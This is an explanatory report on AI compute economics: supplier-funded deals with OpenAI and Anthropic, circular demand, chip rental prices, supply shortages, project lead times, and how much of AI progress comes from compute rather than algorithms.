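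The deal could be very cheap for Nvidia. Its gross margin is about 75%, so chips that sell for $10 billion cost it about $2.5 billion to make. If its whole investment came back as orders it would not otherwise have received, Nvidia would get $10 billion of Anthropic shares for about $2.5 billion. If the same orders would have come anyway, the shares cost Nvidia the full $10 billion.

### What suppliers promised and what they paid

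Announcements usually give the most a supplier might provide. The actual cash can be much less, or arrive years later.

| Arrangement | Largest figure reported | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys OpenAI shares | $100 billion | Replaced by a $30 billion investment |
| Nvidia guarantees OpenAI's leases in Ohio | $250 billion | Signed with a cap of $105 billion; no lease starts before 2028 |
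| Amazon buys OpenAI shares | $50 billion | $35 billion depends on a listing or a technological milestone |
| AMD gives OpenAI rights to AMD shares | $26 billion | Depends on milestones; AMD pays no cash |
| Seven suppliers buy Anthropic shares | $26 billion | Due immediately after Anthropic's listing |
| Nvidia promises to rent capacity from smaller clouds | $36 billion | Shrinks as the clouds find other customers |

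In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest ten instalments of $10 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI installed up to 10 gigawatts of new capacity. Kumar's *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment* recounts that the letter never became a contract. The replacement is smaller, at $30 billion, and its terms also differ, since OpenAI has no duty to buy Nvidia products in return, according to Money.bg's *Nvidia имаше ангажимент за $100 милиарда към OpenAI. Ето как се измъкна* (2026).

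Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2026 that the company's $10 billion investment in Anthropic would probably be its last there too, according to PC Gamer's *I think the opportunity to invest $100 billion in OpenAI*. Eight months later, Nvidia committed another $10 billion to Anthropic.

Nvidia (2026) disclosed in a quarterly report that it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to 26 July 2026, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. That is enough to cover the $30 billion for OpenAI and the first $10 billion for Anthropic, but it also includes stakes in other companies. Nvidia had promised a further $25 billion of such investments.

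Under the terms Nvidia disclosed, its Ohio guarantee requires it to pay only if OpenAI defaults, and then only defined parts of the rent and power bills for about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. The guarantees shrink over the 20-year leases as OpenAI pays its rent, and they end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In exchange, the site will host almost nothing but Nvidia equipment. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes Nvidia as agreeing to spend up to $105 billion on the campus, but the disclosed terms commit it to spending only if OpenAI defaults.

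In AMD's deal, by contrast, the supplier gives the customer its own shares. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and received warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) over 160 million AMD shares, then worth more than $26 billion. The warrants depend on milestones, according to AllMind AI, a market-news service. If OpenAI earns all the warrants and pays little for the shares, they amount to a rebate of about $4.3 billion per gigawatt. If AMD's equipment costs about as much as the Google chips in Anthropic's programme, roughly $34 billion per gigawatt, the rebate is about an eighth of the price.

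Amazon and Google are both among Anthropic's largest suppliers of compute. Each also owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the listing price of $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These market values include large gains on shares bought earlier, so they do not show how much cash the two companies invested.

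In the November placement, Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each; AMD committed $2.5 billion; Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft committed $1 billion each; and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC committed $500 million. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?* reports that these investors' shares carry no votes. The shares carry the same economic rights as those sold to the public, according to Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026).

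The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed computing and infrastructure among the uses of the money, along with working capital and general expenses. The money need not return to the company that invested it, because Anthropic could spend Nvidia's investment on Google's chips.

### Would developers have bought the compute anyway?

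When suppliers fund their customers' purchases, the money adds to the demand for compute only if outside investors would have refused to fund them. If outside investors would have provided the money anyway, the deals are discounts or ordinary credit, and they mostly affect which supplier wins the order.

Some of the best evidence for added demand comes from Nvidia. It told shareholders that model makers and AI clouds (smaller companies that rent out AI chips) need a great deal of compute but "currently lack" access to long-term contracts and investment-grade financing. Nvidia had a motive to argue this, since it was explaining why it had taken on their risks, but lenders have acted as if it were true. Most lenders to Anthropic's programme wanted Broadcom's protection, though some lent without it and charged more.

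Nvidia's statement also suggests that both views can be partly right. A developer may have customers who want its product and still be unable to get a 20-year loan. In that case, a supplier's guarantee leads to purchases that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

Revenue from end customers is the most direct test, and Anthropic does well on it. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in $33.2 billion and spent about $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure, Observer reports. Customers who pay by usage provided 79% of that revenue. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic moves toward historic IPO as revenue reaches $16.3B* (2026) adds that more than half of the Fortune 500 each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over a year. Anthropic could therefore have paid for the compute it used in 2026 without supplier investment, though it would have had less left for everything else. Its commitments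 from late 2027 onwards are much larger than its current revenue, which does not show whether customers will pay for them.

OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is $15 billion more than its expected revenue, so investors have to cover at least the difference.

Suppliers also provide a larger share of OpenAI's new money than of Anthropic's. Amazon and Nvidia provided about two-thirds of OpenAI's March round, or 52% without Amazon's conditional $35 billion. SoftBank, the other large investor in that round, owns the company developing the Ohio campus. For Anthropic, the suppliers' share is about a quarter. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic was due to receive about $79.4 billion from the public offering, with the rest of the $81.3 billion going to existing shareholders who sold. The suppliers' $26 billion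 brings Anthropic's total to $105.4 billion. Outside investors were willing to invest three times as much as the suppliers at the same price, which is strong evidence against the idea that only suppliers would fund Anthropic.

If Nvidia's $100 billion plan had been supporting its sales, the plan's collapse should have hurt them. But Fortune (2025) reports that in December 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company's forecast of about $500 billion in demand for its latest systems included nothing from the planned deal. OpenAI was buying Nvidia chips indirectly, through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia's sales kept growing after the plan shrank, though this is limited evidence because Amazon committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI at about the same time, and that money may have replaced Nvidia's.

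Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit on the effect. In the six months to July, its purchases of shares in other companies equalled 24% of its revenue of $177.8 billion. Revenue rose by $87 billion from a year earlier, and the share purchases rose by $41 billion. Even if all of that extra $41 billion had immediately been spent on Nvidia chips, it would explain less than half of the revenue growth. The true fraction must be smaller, since some of the money went into companies that buy few AI chips and some reached other suppliers. This limit does not include sales that depend on Nvidia's guarantees or rental promises.

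Most of Nvidia's data-centre sales go to hyperscalers, which can borrow without its help. They bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion it sold in the quarter to October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Sales to AI clouds, industry and other enterprises were $47.5 billion, but they grew by 195% in a year, compared with 71% for hyperscalers. This second group includes the customers that Nvidia supports, along with many that it does not support.

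Competition gives suppliers another reason to invest. Fortune (2025) reports that when Huang defended the investments in November 2025, he stressed the importance of Nvidia's chips powering all the leading models. The near-exclusive terms in Ohio and AMD's rebate fit this explanation, since each steers OpenAI's spending towards one supplier. Neither is evidence that OpenAI would otherwise have spent less in total.

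Data on how much installed capacity is being used would help settle the question, and Nvidia's $36 billion of rental commitments will provide some evidence. Under these commitments, an AI cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia agrees to rent capacity from it, typically for six years. The cloud company can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers a better price. If the commitments shrink quickly, other customers wanted the capacity and the cloud companies only needed reassurance. If Nvidia ends up renting much of the capacity itself, it will have paid for some of its own sales.

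Lenders will provide a second test. In August 2026 Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock and other large investors to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The investors are to judge the risks themselves, with at most limited support from Nvidia. If they lend on that basis, customers will need less money from suppliers.

The evidence so far suggests that most of Anthropic's current compute would have had buyers and funding even without its suppliers' support. That support matters more for OpenAI, smaller clouds, and capacity that will not earn revenue for years.

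### How a fall would spread

A weaker supplier can pass its trouble to its customers and then get it back. Suppose Nvidia's sales drop and its share price falls. Its shareholders become less willing to let it invest in developers or guarantee their leases. The developers then buy less compute, which lowers Nvidia's sales again. If each round of cuts is a fixed fraction of the one before:

total fall in sales = first fall ÷ (1 − a × b)

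Here *a* is how much funding a supplier withdraws for each dollar of sales it loses, and *b* is how much its customers cut their spending with it for each dollar of funding they lose. The debate over circular demand is largely about the size of *b*, which is close to 1 if nobody else will fund the purchases and close to 0 if other investors replace the lost funding.

For illustration, this example sets *a* at 0.24, the ratio of Nvidia's share purchases to its revenue. An initial fall of $10 billion then grows to about $13.2 billion if *b* is 1, but only to $10.5 billion if *b* is 0.2. In a panic, *a* could be much higher because shareholders react to their fears as well as to current sales.

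The Ohio guarantee shows part of this process. In late July 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion of financing for the campus, and Nvidia's shares fell 5%. Within three weeks the company had cut the proposal to less than $120 billion, although its sales were still growing. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, argues that the share price caused the cut. The *Journal* also reported that Nvidia made the change to address investors' concerns about its exposure, which is stronger evidence for this than the timing alone.

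Nvidia did this by covering fewer gigawatts. The first proposal came to $25 billion per gigawatt for 10 gigawatts, and the signed version comes to about the same per gigawatt for 4.25 gigawatts, if the two measures of capacity are comparable. Nvidia can choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts later. For now, nearly half of the roughly 8 gigawatts OpenAI has agreed to secure lacks Nvidia's backing, and a fall in Nvidia's shares could make that backing harder to get. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders had been looking to Nvidia's credit instead.

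OpenAI's AMD warrants carry a similar risk. Shares worth $26 billion when the deal was announced would be worth about $15.6 billion if AMD's share price fell by 40%. OpenAI would have to find the other $10.4 billion elsewhere or buy less.

Guarantees would cost suppliers like Nvidia the most when their own sales are falling, because a customer like OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak. Nvidia could probably bear the loss, since the $105 billion is spread over leases of 20 years and the company earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Smaller clouds have much less money to cover a default.

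A fall could also spread to the companies that supply Nvidia. By October 2026 Nvidia had committed $390 billion to components and manufacturing capacity, of which $203 billion falls due in its next financial year. It can cancel or reschedule some of these orders, which would pass the loss on to its suppliers. Micron, which makes memory chips, and TSMC, which manufactures processors, could then lose sales while their new Anthropic shares lost value. Cyprus Mail reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its reliance on a few cloud and chip suppliers creates "dependencies and potential vulnerabilities".

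A brief fall in the market did not start such a spiral. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq, the technology-heavy stock index, had its largest one-day drop in 19 months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). Five days later Anthropic disclosed the seven suppliers' $26 billion, and the following week it sold its shares above the planned price range. But the suppliers' sales were still at or near record levels, and a lasting drop in orders would be a much harder test.

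## Can more money buy more compute while chips and power are short?

Microsoft told investors in July 2026 to expect capital expenditure of more than $50 billion in the quarter to September, but it spent $45.2 billion. Martin (2026), in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, puts its free cash flow for the quarter at $18.6 billion, so it was not short of money. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that outside providers had delivered some computing capacity late. Microsoft's capital expenditure includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat like purchases, so a rented cluster of chips counts only once the provider hands it over.

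Microsoft cut its annual forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, and Hood expected spending to speed up in the first half of 2027 as the late capacity arrived, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*. IREN, one of the smaller AI clouds, moved a revenue target of more than $4 billion a year into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

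Hood's explanation leaves open whether the providers lacked chips, power or money. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) reports that investors feared higher interest rates would make borrowing too expensive for the newer cloud companies and that lenders would start to pull out. If a small provider can't borrow, it may deliver late to its large customer.

### What a doubling of spending buys

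Economists measure how far supply responds to price with the price elasticity of supply, which is the percentage rise in quantity that follows a 1% rise in price. Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so if the elasticity (ε) is constant:

growth in quantity = (growth in spending)^(ε ÷ (1 + ε))

growth in price = (growth in spending)^(1 ÷ (1 + ε))

Suppose the supply elasticity is 0.5 and buyers double their spending. They get 26% more compute (a factor of 2^(1/3)), and the price per unit rises by 59% (a factor of 2^(2/3)).

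The value of 0.5 is illustrative. At an elasticity of zero, doubling the spending would double the price without buying any more compute. At an elasticity of 2, quantity would rise by 59% and price by 26%. The true value depends heavily on how long suppliers have to respond, since a week is too short to build a data centre but five years is long enough to build new chip factories.

Market totals are a poor guide to the elasticity. The four largest hyperscalers' capex in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing 1.84 by 2.5 suggests that spending per unit of new compute fell by about a quarter, though capex also pays for buildings and warehouses. The price fell while spending rose because chips improved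 and manufacturers had expanded capacity in response to earlier orders. Estimating the elasticity requires a jump in demand over a period too short for either change to matter much.

### Rental prices since late 2025

The winter of 2025–26 came close to that. Programmers began using AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks and use far more compute than chatbots. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Capacity available without a long contract sold out for every type of chip. In May, Epoch AI reported that rental prices had risen roughly 30%, and it thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

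Chip buyers had largely switched to newer models by then, so higher rents could bring few more H100s into use. The increase also followed a long decline. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026, about the same as in mid-2024.

Rents have risen much more for newer chips. From January to October 2026, they rose by 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 120% for its B200, but only 35% for the older H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The figures come from Ornn, a compute marketplace, through the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The venture firm owns shares in OpenAI, and its crypto fund led Ornn's first funding round, so it benefits if investors believe demand is strong.

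Advertised prices show a similar pattern. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) found that the median hourly price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones. Some of the rise for the newest group may reflect a change in which chip models providers listed.

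Advertised and actual rental prices can differ by as much as prices rise in a year. In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed transactions and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing a transaction price from January with an advertised price from October would greatly overstate the increase.

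In late November SpaceX, which owns xAI, cut its rent for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, according to SemiAnalysis, as reported in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. The cut is weak evidence that market prices are falling, because SpaceX had been charging far more than others. On 28 November the two main Blackwell chips rented for $9.52 and $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

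H200 rentals are a better sign that the market may be easing. Anthropic reportedly chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's latest transaction price of $6.53. SpaceX also plans to install newer chips next year, which gives it a reason to rent out the old ones quickly.

### What is in short supply

Memory is the best-documented shortage. An AI chip needs fast memory beside it to hold the model and the text it is processing. The H200 has the same peak calculating speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it now rents for more than twice as much. The two prices come from different weeks and may have been measured differently, but a gap that wide suggests customers are paying largely for memory.

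Memory costs are also raising the price of new equipment. Narahari (2026), in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*, cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia told large customers to expect price increases of more than 15% on servers shipping in early 2027. If prices rise 15%, a fixed budget buys 13% fewer servers. Hood said that higher memory and storage costs would account for some of the growth she expected in Microsoft's capex. That portion of the growth will buy no extra compute. Alderson, a blogger, argued in January 2026 that memory supply would limit the build-out more than capital would, and prices since then fit his argument.

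Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. Few factories can do it at scale, so it can delay finished chips even when processors are plentiful. Broadcom still shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Because the new chips were also more powerful, the computing power shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, Epoch AI estimates. Packaging capacity for TPUs must have grown quickly, though that may have left less for other customers.

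S&P Global Energy cites an estimate that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the AI servers that manufacturers expect to ship. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's summary of findings has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, so builders would need to finish the equivalent of more than one such site every month.

A data centre also needs a grid connection, and the local utility may have to build lines and substations to provide it. A site that already has a connection is therefore valuable even before anyone builds on it, as Anthropic's building programme showed. Some builders generate their own power instead, which helps explain why SemiAnalysis found that prices had jumped for gas turbines, as well as for memory, fibre-optic cable and data-centre space. Mint also mentions local opposition, which money alone may not overcome.

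These inputs have to arrive together, because chips can't run without power. Microsoft has lately spent a larger share of its budget on the inputs it can use soonest. About 75% of its capex in the quarter to September went on short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier, UDN reports. It can keep spending this way only while it has powered buildings to put the chips in.

### One developer can outbid the others

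A single developer can increase its compute much faster than total supply grows by renting capacity that someone else would have used. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal shifted compute from xAI to Anthropic without adding to the world's supply.

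The elasticity formula shows how this advantage shrinks as a buyer grows. In the table, one buyer doubles its spending, everyone else spends the same as before, all buyers pay the same price, and the elasticity is 0.5.

| Buyer's share of world spending at the start | Buyer's compute | Price | Everyone else's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +88% | +7% | −6% |
| 20% | +77% | +13% | −11% |
| 80% | +35% | +48% | −32% |
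| 100% | +26% | +59% | None left |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, which puts them near the second row of the table. Smaller buyers lose out. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes start-ups struggling to compete with the largest companies for capacity, and brokers raising money to help them find it.

The leading AI companies ran short of compute even though they could outbid others. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at peak hours, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video-generation service, as use of its coding assistant surged. Most of the world's chips were already under contract, and even a rich buyer has to wait for a contract to end or pay the holder to give it up.

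Epoch AI has illustrated how long the two companies could keep growing by taking a larger share of the world's compute. In its example, they start with 20%, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year and theirs 3.5-fold, they would reach 80% in about four years. If theirs tripled while the world's still grew 2.5-fold, it would take between seven and eight. Google, Meta and xAI are also expanding, which would use up the remaining share sooner.

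After that, the leaders' compute can grow only about as fast as world production. Epoch AI estimates that the industry would have to more than double its capex every year to keep quadrupling its compute, even with better chips. If compute per dollar improves by 30% a year, capex would have to multiply by about 3.1 each year (4 ÷ 1.3), going from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029. A trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's annual output, and Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy.

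### Do larger projects take longer?

In September 2025, Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, argued that compute would soon grow more slowly because larger projects have longer lead times. They estimated how long a developer must wait at each scale of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
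| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Edelman and Ho also assume that investors would fund a thousandfold expansion one step at a time, waiting to see what each finished system earns before deciding on the next. Longer lead times therefore delay every later decision.

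Edelman and Ho consider a developer with a trillion dollars' worth of compute. OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth in 2025, and at growth of 2.2-fold each year it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, they put the date at about 2035. Epoch AI estimates that one 1.1-gigawatt data centre costs $35 billion, so a trillion dollars would pay for about 29 of them.

If OpenAI grows in steps of 2.2 times and finishes each step before starting the next, the delay is about five years. Each step is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it adds about a third of a year to the lead time. The first step takes 0.34 years longer than before, the second 0.68, and so on, for a total of 5.1 years over five steps. But if OpenAI orders each step before the last one is running, the waits overlap. The total delay is only the increase in lead time between the first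 project and the last, about 1.8 years, and the date is around 2032.

Developers have been ordering compute in advance. Anthropic, for example, has signed contracts that run to 2045 without waiting to see the returns on the first of them. Edelman and Ho acknowledged that investors might be able to judge returns before a system is deployed, that builders can start on permits before the money arrives, and that xAI built Colossus in 122 days. They still expected a slowdown, but said the effect could be about half as large.

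Construction has been fast since September 2025. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site was about 300,000 H100e that month and reached 760,000 by the end of May 2026. Its data show the record doubling every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Prometheus site went from nothing to that record in eight months. Edelman and Ho had expected Meta's larger Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 Epoch AI projected that it would have 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. Hyperion had no working capacity in April 2026, so that date could still slip.

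Developers' spending has also grown faster than the 2.2 times a year that Edelman and Ho started from. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that spending was growing three times a year at OpenAI and four times a year at Anthropic, which spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

None of this refutes the argument, because work on many of the sites that opened in this period began before September 2025, and at a smaller scale. Epoch AI projects slower growth for later sites, with the record rising from 1.1 million H100e in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, a doubling every ten months instead of every seven. Companies may still announce sites that would restore the faster pace. Epoch AI also found that worldwide additions of compute grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, with no statistically significant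 slowing within the later period.

The construction record is therefore evidence against a delay as long as five years, because developers did not wait between steps, but it is consistent with a shorter delay. The best test will come between 2027 and 2029, when the very large sites are due and some of the capacity will depend on new chip factories.

### When money is the limit

Money did not limit Microsoft's or Anthropic's compute in 2026. Microsoft had cash it could not spend on schedule, and Anthropic had more demand than capacity. More capital would have helped either company buy chips that would otherwise have gone to others, but it would have added little to the world's supply that year.

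Nvidia told its shareholders that smaller AI clouds already lacked good access to credit, and the hyperscalers are getting closer to the same limit. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capex at the four largest hyperscalers and Oracle would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter. Martin reports that Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading in October when the company disclosed negative free cash flow. Alphabet still expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027 despite investors' unease.

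Capital matters most for compute that will arrive several years from now. A chip factory that opens in 2031 needs funding in 2026 or 2027, and a company will build it only if it expects demand to stay high long enough to repay the cost. A single year of heavy spending mostly raises prices, because new factories take longer than that to build. Several years of heavy spending, backed by long purchase commitments, can pay for new factories and power plants. If the elasticity of supply rose from 0.5 to 3 over that time, a doubling of spending would raise the quantity of compute by 68% instead of 26%, and the price by only 19%.

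Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, expects the shortage to pass because a trillion dollars or more of data-centre investment is on the way, along with further investment in chip factories. He also notes that the surge in demand in early 2026 came largely from one use, software development.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) is less optimistic. It estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. The demand estimate is highly uncertain because it relies on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes. Even so, demand growth would have to fall far before supply could catch up. Better hardware is helping. Epoch AI's November estimates show that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

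## How much of AI progress comes from the compute that money buys?

Frontier developers spend so much on compute partly because they can roughly predict how much a larger training run will improve a model. They make these predictions with scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs of different sizes.

### What a larger training run buys

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It is usually called the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained:

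L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponents α (about 0.34) and β (about 0.28) determine how fast the loss falls as the model and its data grow.

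Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a budget of C operations limits the developer to C ≈ 6ND. If the developer picks the N and D that give the lowest loss for that budget, the loss above E falls as a power of compute:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ ÷ (α + β)) ≈ C^(−0.154)

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 30% of the loss above E. If that loss starts at 100, it falls to 70 with ten times the compute, 49 with a hundred times and 35 with a thousand times. If the first tenfold increase raises the cost of a run from $10 million to $100 million, the second adds another $900 million for the same proportional reduction.

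Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving a model's loss above the irreducible level, E, takes about 90 times the compute. But the exponent relating loss to compute is uncertain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 in small models, and with that value halving would take about 1,700 times the compute.

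Loss measures little of what a model can do for its users. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The paper's estimates imply that using ten times the training compute with the same methods adds about 0.39, a little over a third of the difference between the two models.

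GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is a fair test of this. OpenAI gave it about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and it scores 0.49 higher, slightly more than compute alone would predict. The newsletter writer tmychow reached a similar result in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* by extrapolating from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024. More compute was still improving models as expected, but cheaper ways of improving them had appeared.

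### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The Chinchilla law describes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then post-train the model to make it useful. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.

Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers then used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, for about a hundredth of the price. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as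 one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training.

Post-training compute could not stay cheap for long. One estimate had it growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and tripling it after that would be expensive.

Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which has diminishing returns too. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 10% chance of success, and a checker can recognise a correct answer. The model then solves the problem 65% of the time with 10 attempts, 88% with 20 and 99% with 40.

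A developer pays for training once but for inference every time the model answers. The cheaper model in Epoch AI's example saves $180 million in pre-training. If its longer answers cost one cent more each, the saving disappears after 18 billion answers. Part of the progress from reasoning therefore depends on compute that doesn't appear in the training budget.

Inference costs also affect training. Developers often use a smaller model and much more data than would be optimal under the Chinchilla scaling law, which makes training less efficient but each answer cheaper.

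### Dividing the growth between compute and algorithms

Training compute and algorithmic progress multiply to give effective compute, so their contributions add up on a logarithmic scale. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic progress is threefold:

compute's share = ln 5 ÷ (ln 5 + ln 3) ≈ 59%

If algorithmic progress is sixfold, compute's share is about 47%. Compute also accounts for that share of the growth in capability if capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, as it does on Ho and colleagues' scale.

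Uncertainty about compute growth has little effect on the estimate that compute accounts for 59% of AI progress. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that growth is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives a share between 56% and 62%.

Spending accounts for only part of compute's contribution to AI progress, because chips also improve. Higher spending and better use of chips together account for a factor of about 3.4 in the fivefold growth in compute. That is 45% of the growth in effective compute if algorithmic progress is threefold, and 36% if it is sixfold. Some of this growth comes from running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

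### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The threefold estimate comes from an earlier paper by Ho and others, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given performance fell. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

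The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues used their capability scale instead:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods but use different amounts of compute, so the slope across them isolates the effect of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold progress a year.

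Estimates of algorithmic progress from the three model families range from fourfold a year with Llama 2 to 20-fold with Llama 3.1. Including statistical error widens the range to between no progress and 50-fold a year. The estimate is ninefold a year when based on the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones. All these estimates assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs.

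Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published a higher estimate of catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The weighted average of the rates these lines show is 60-fold progress a year, and the median is 16-fold. The author expected about 20-fold progress in the following year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 200-fold.

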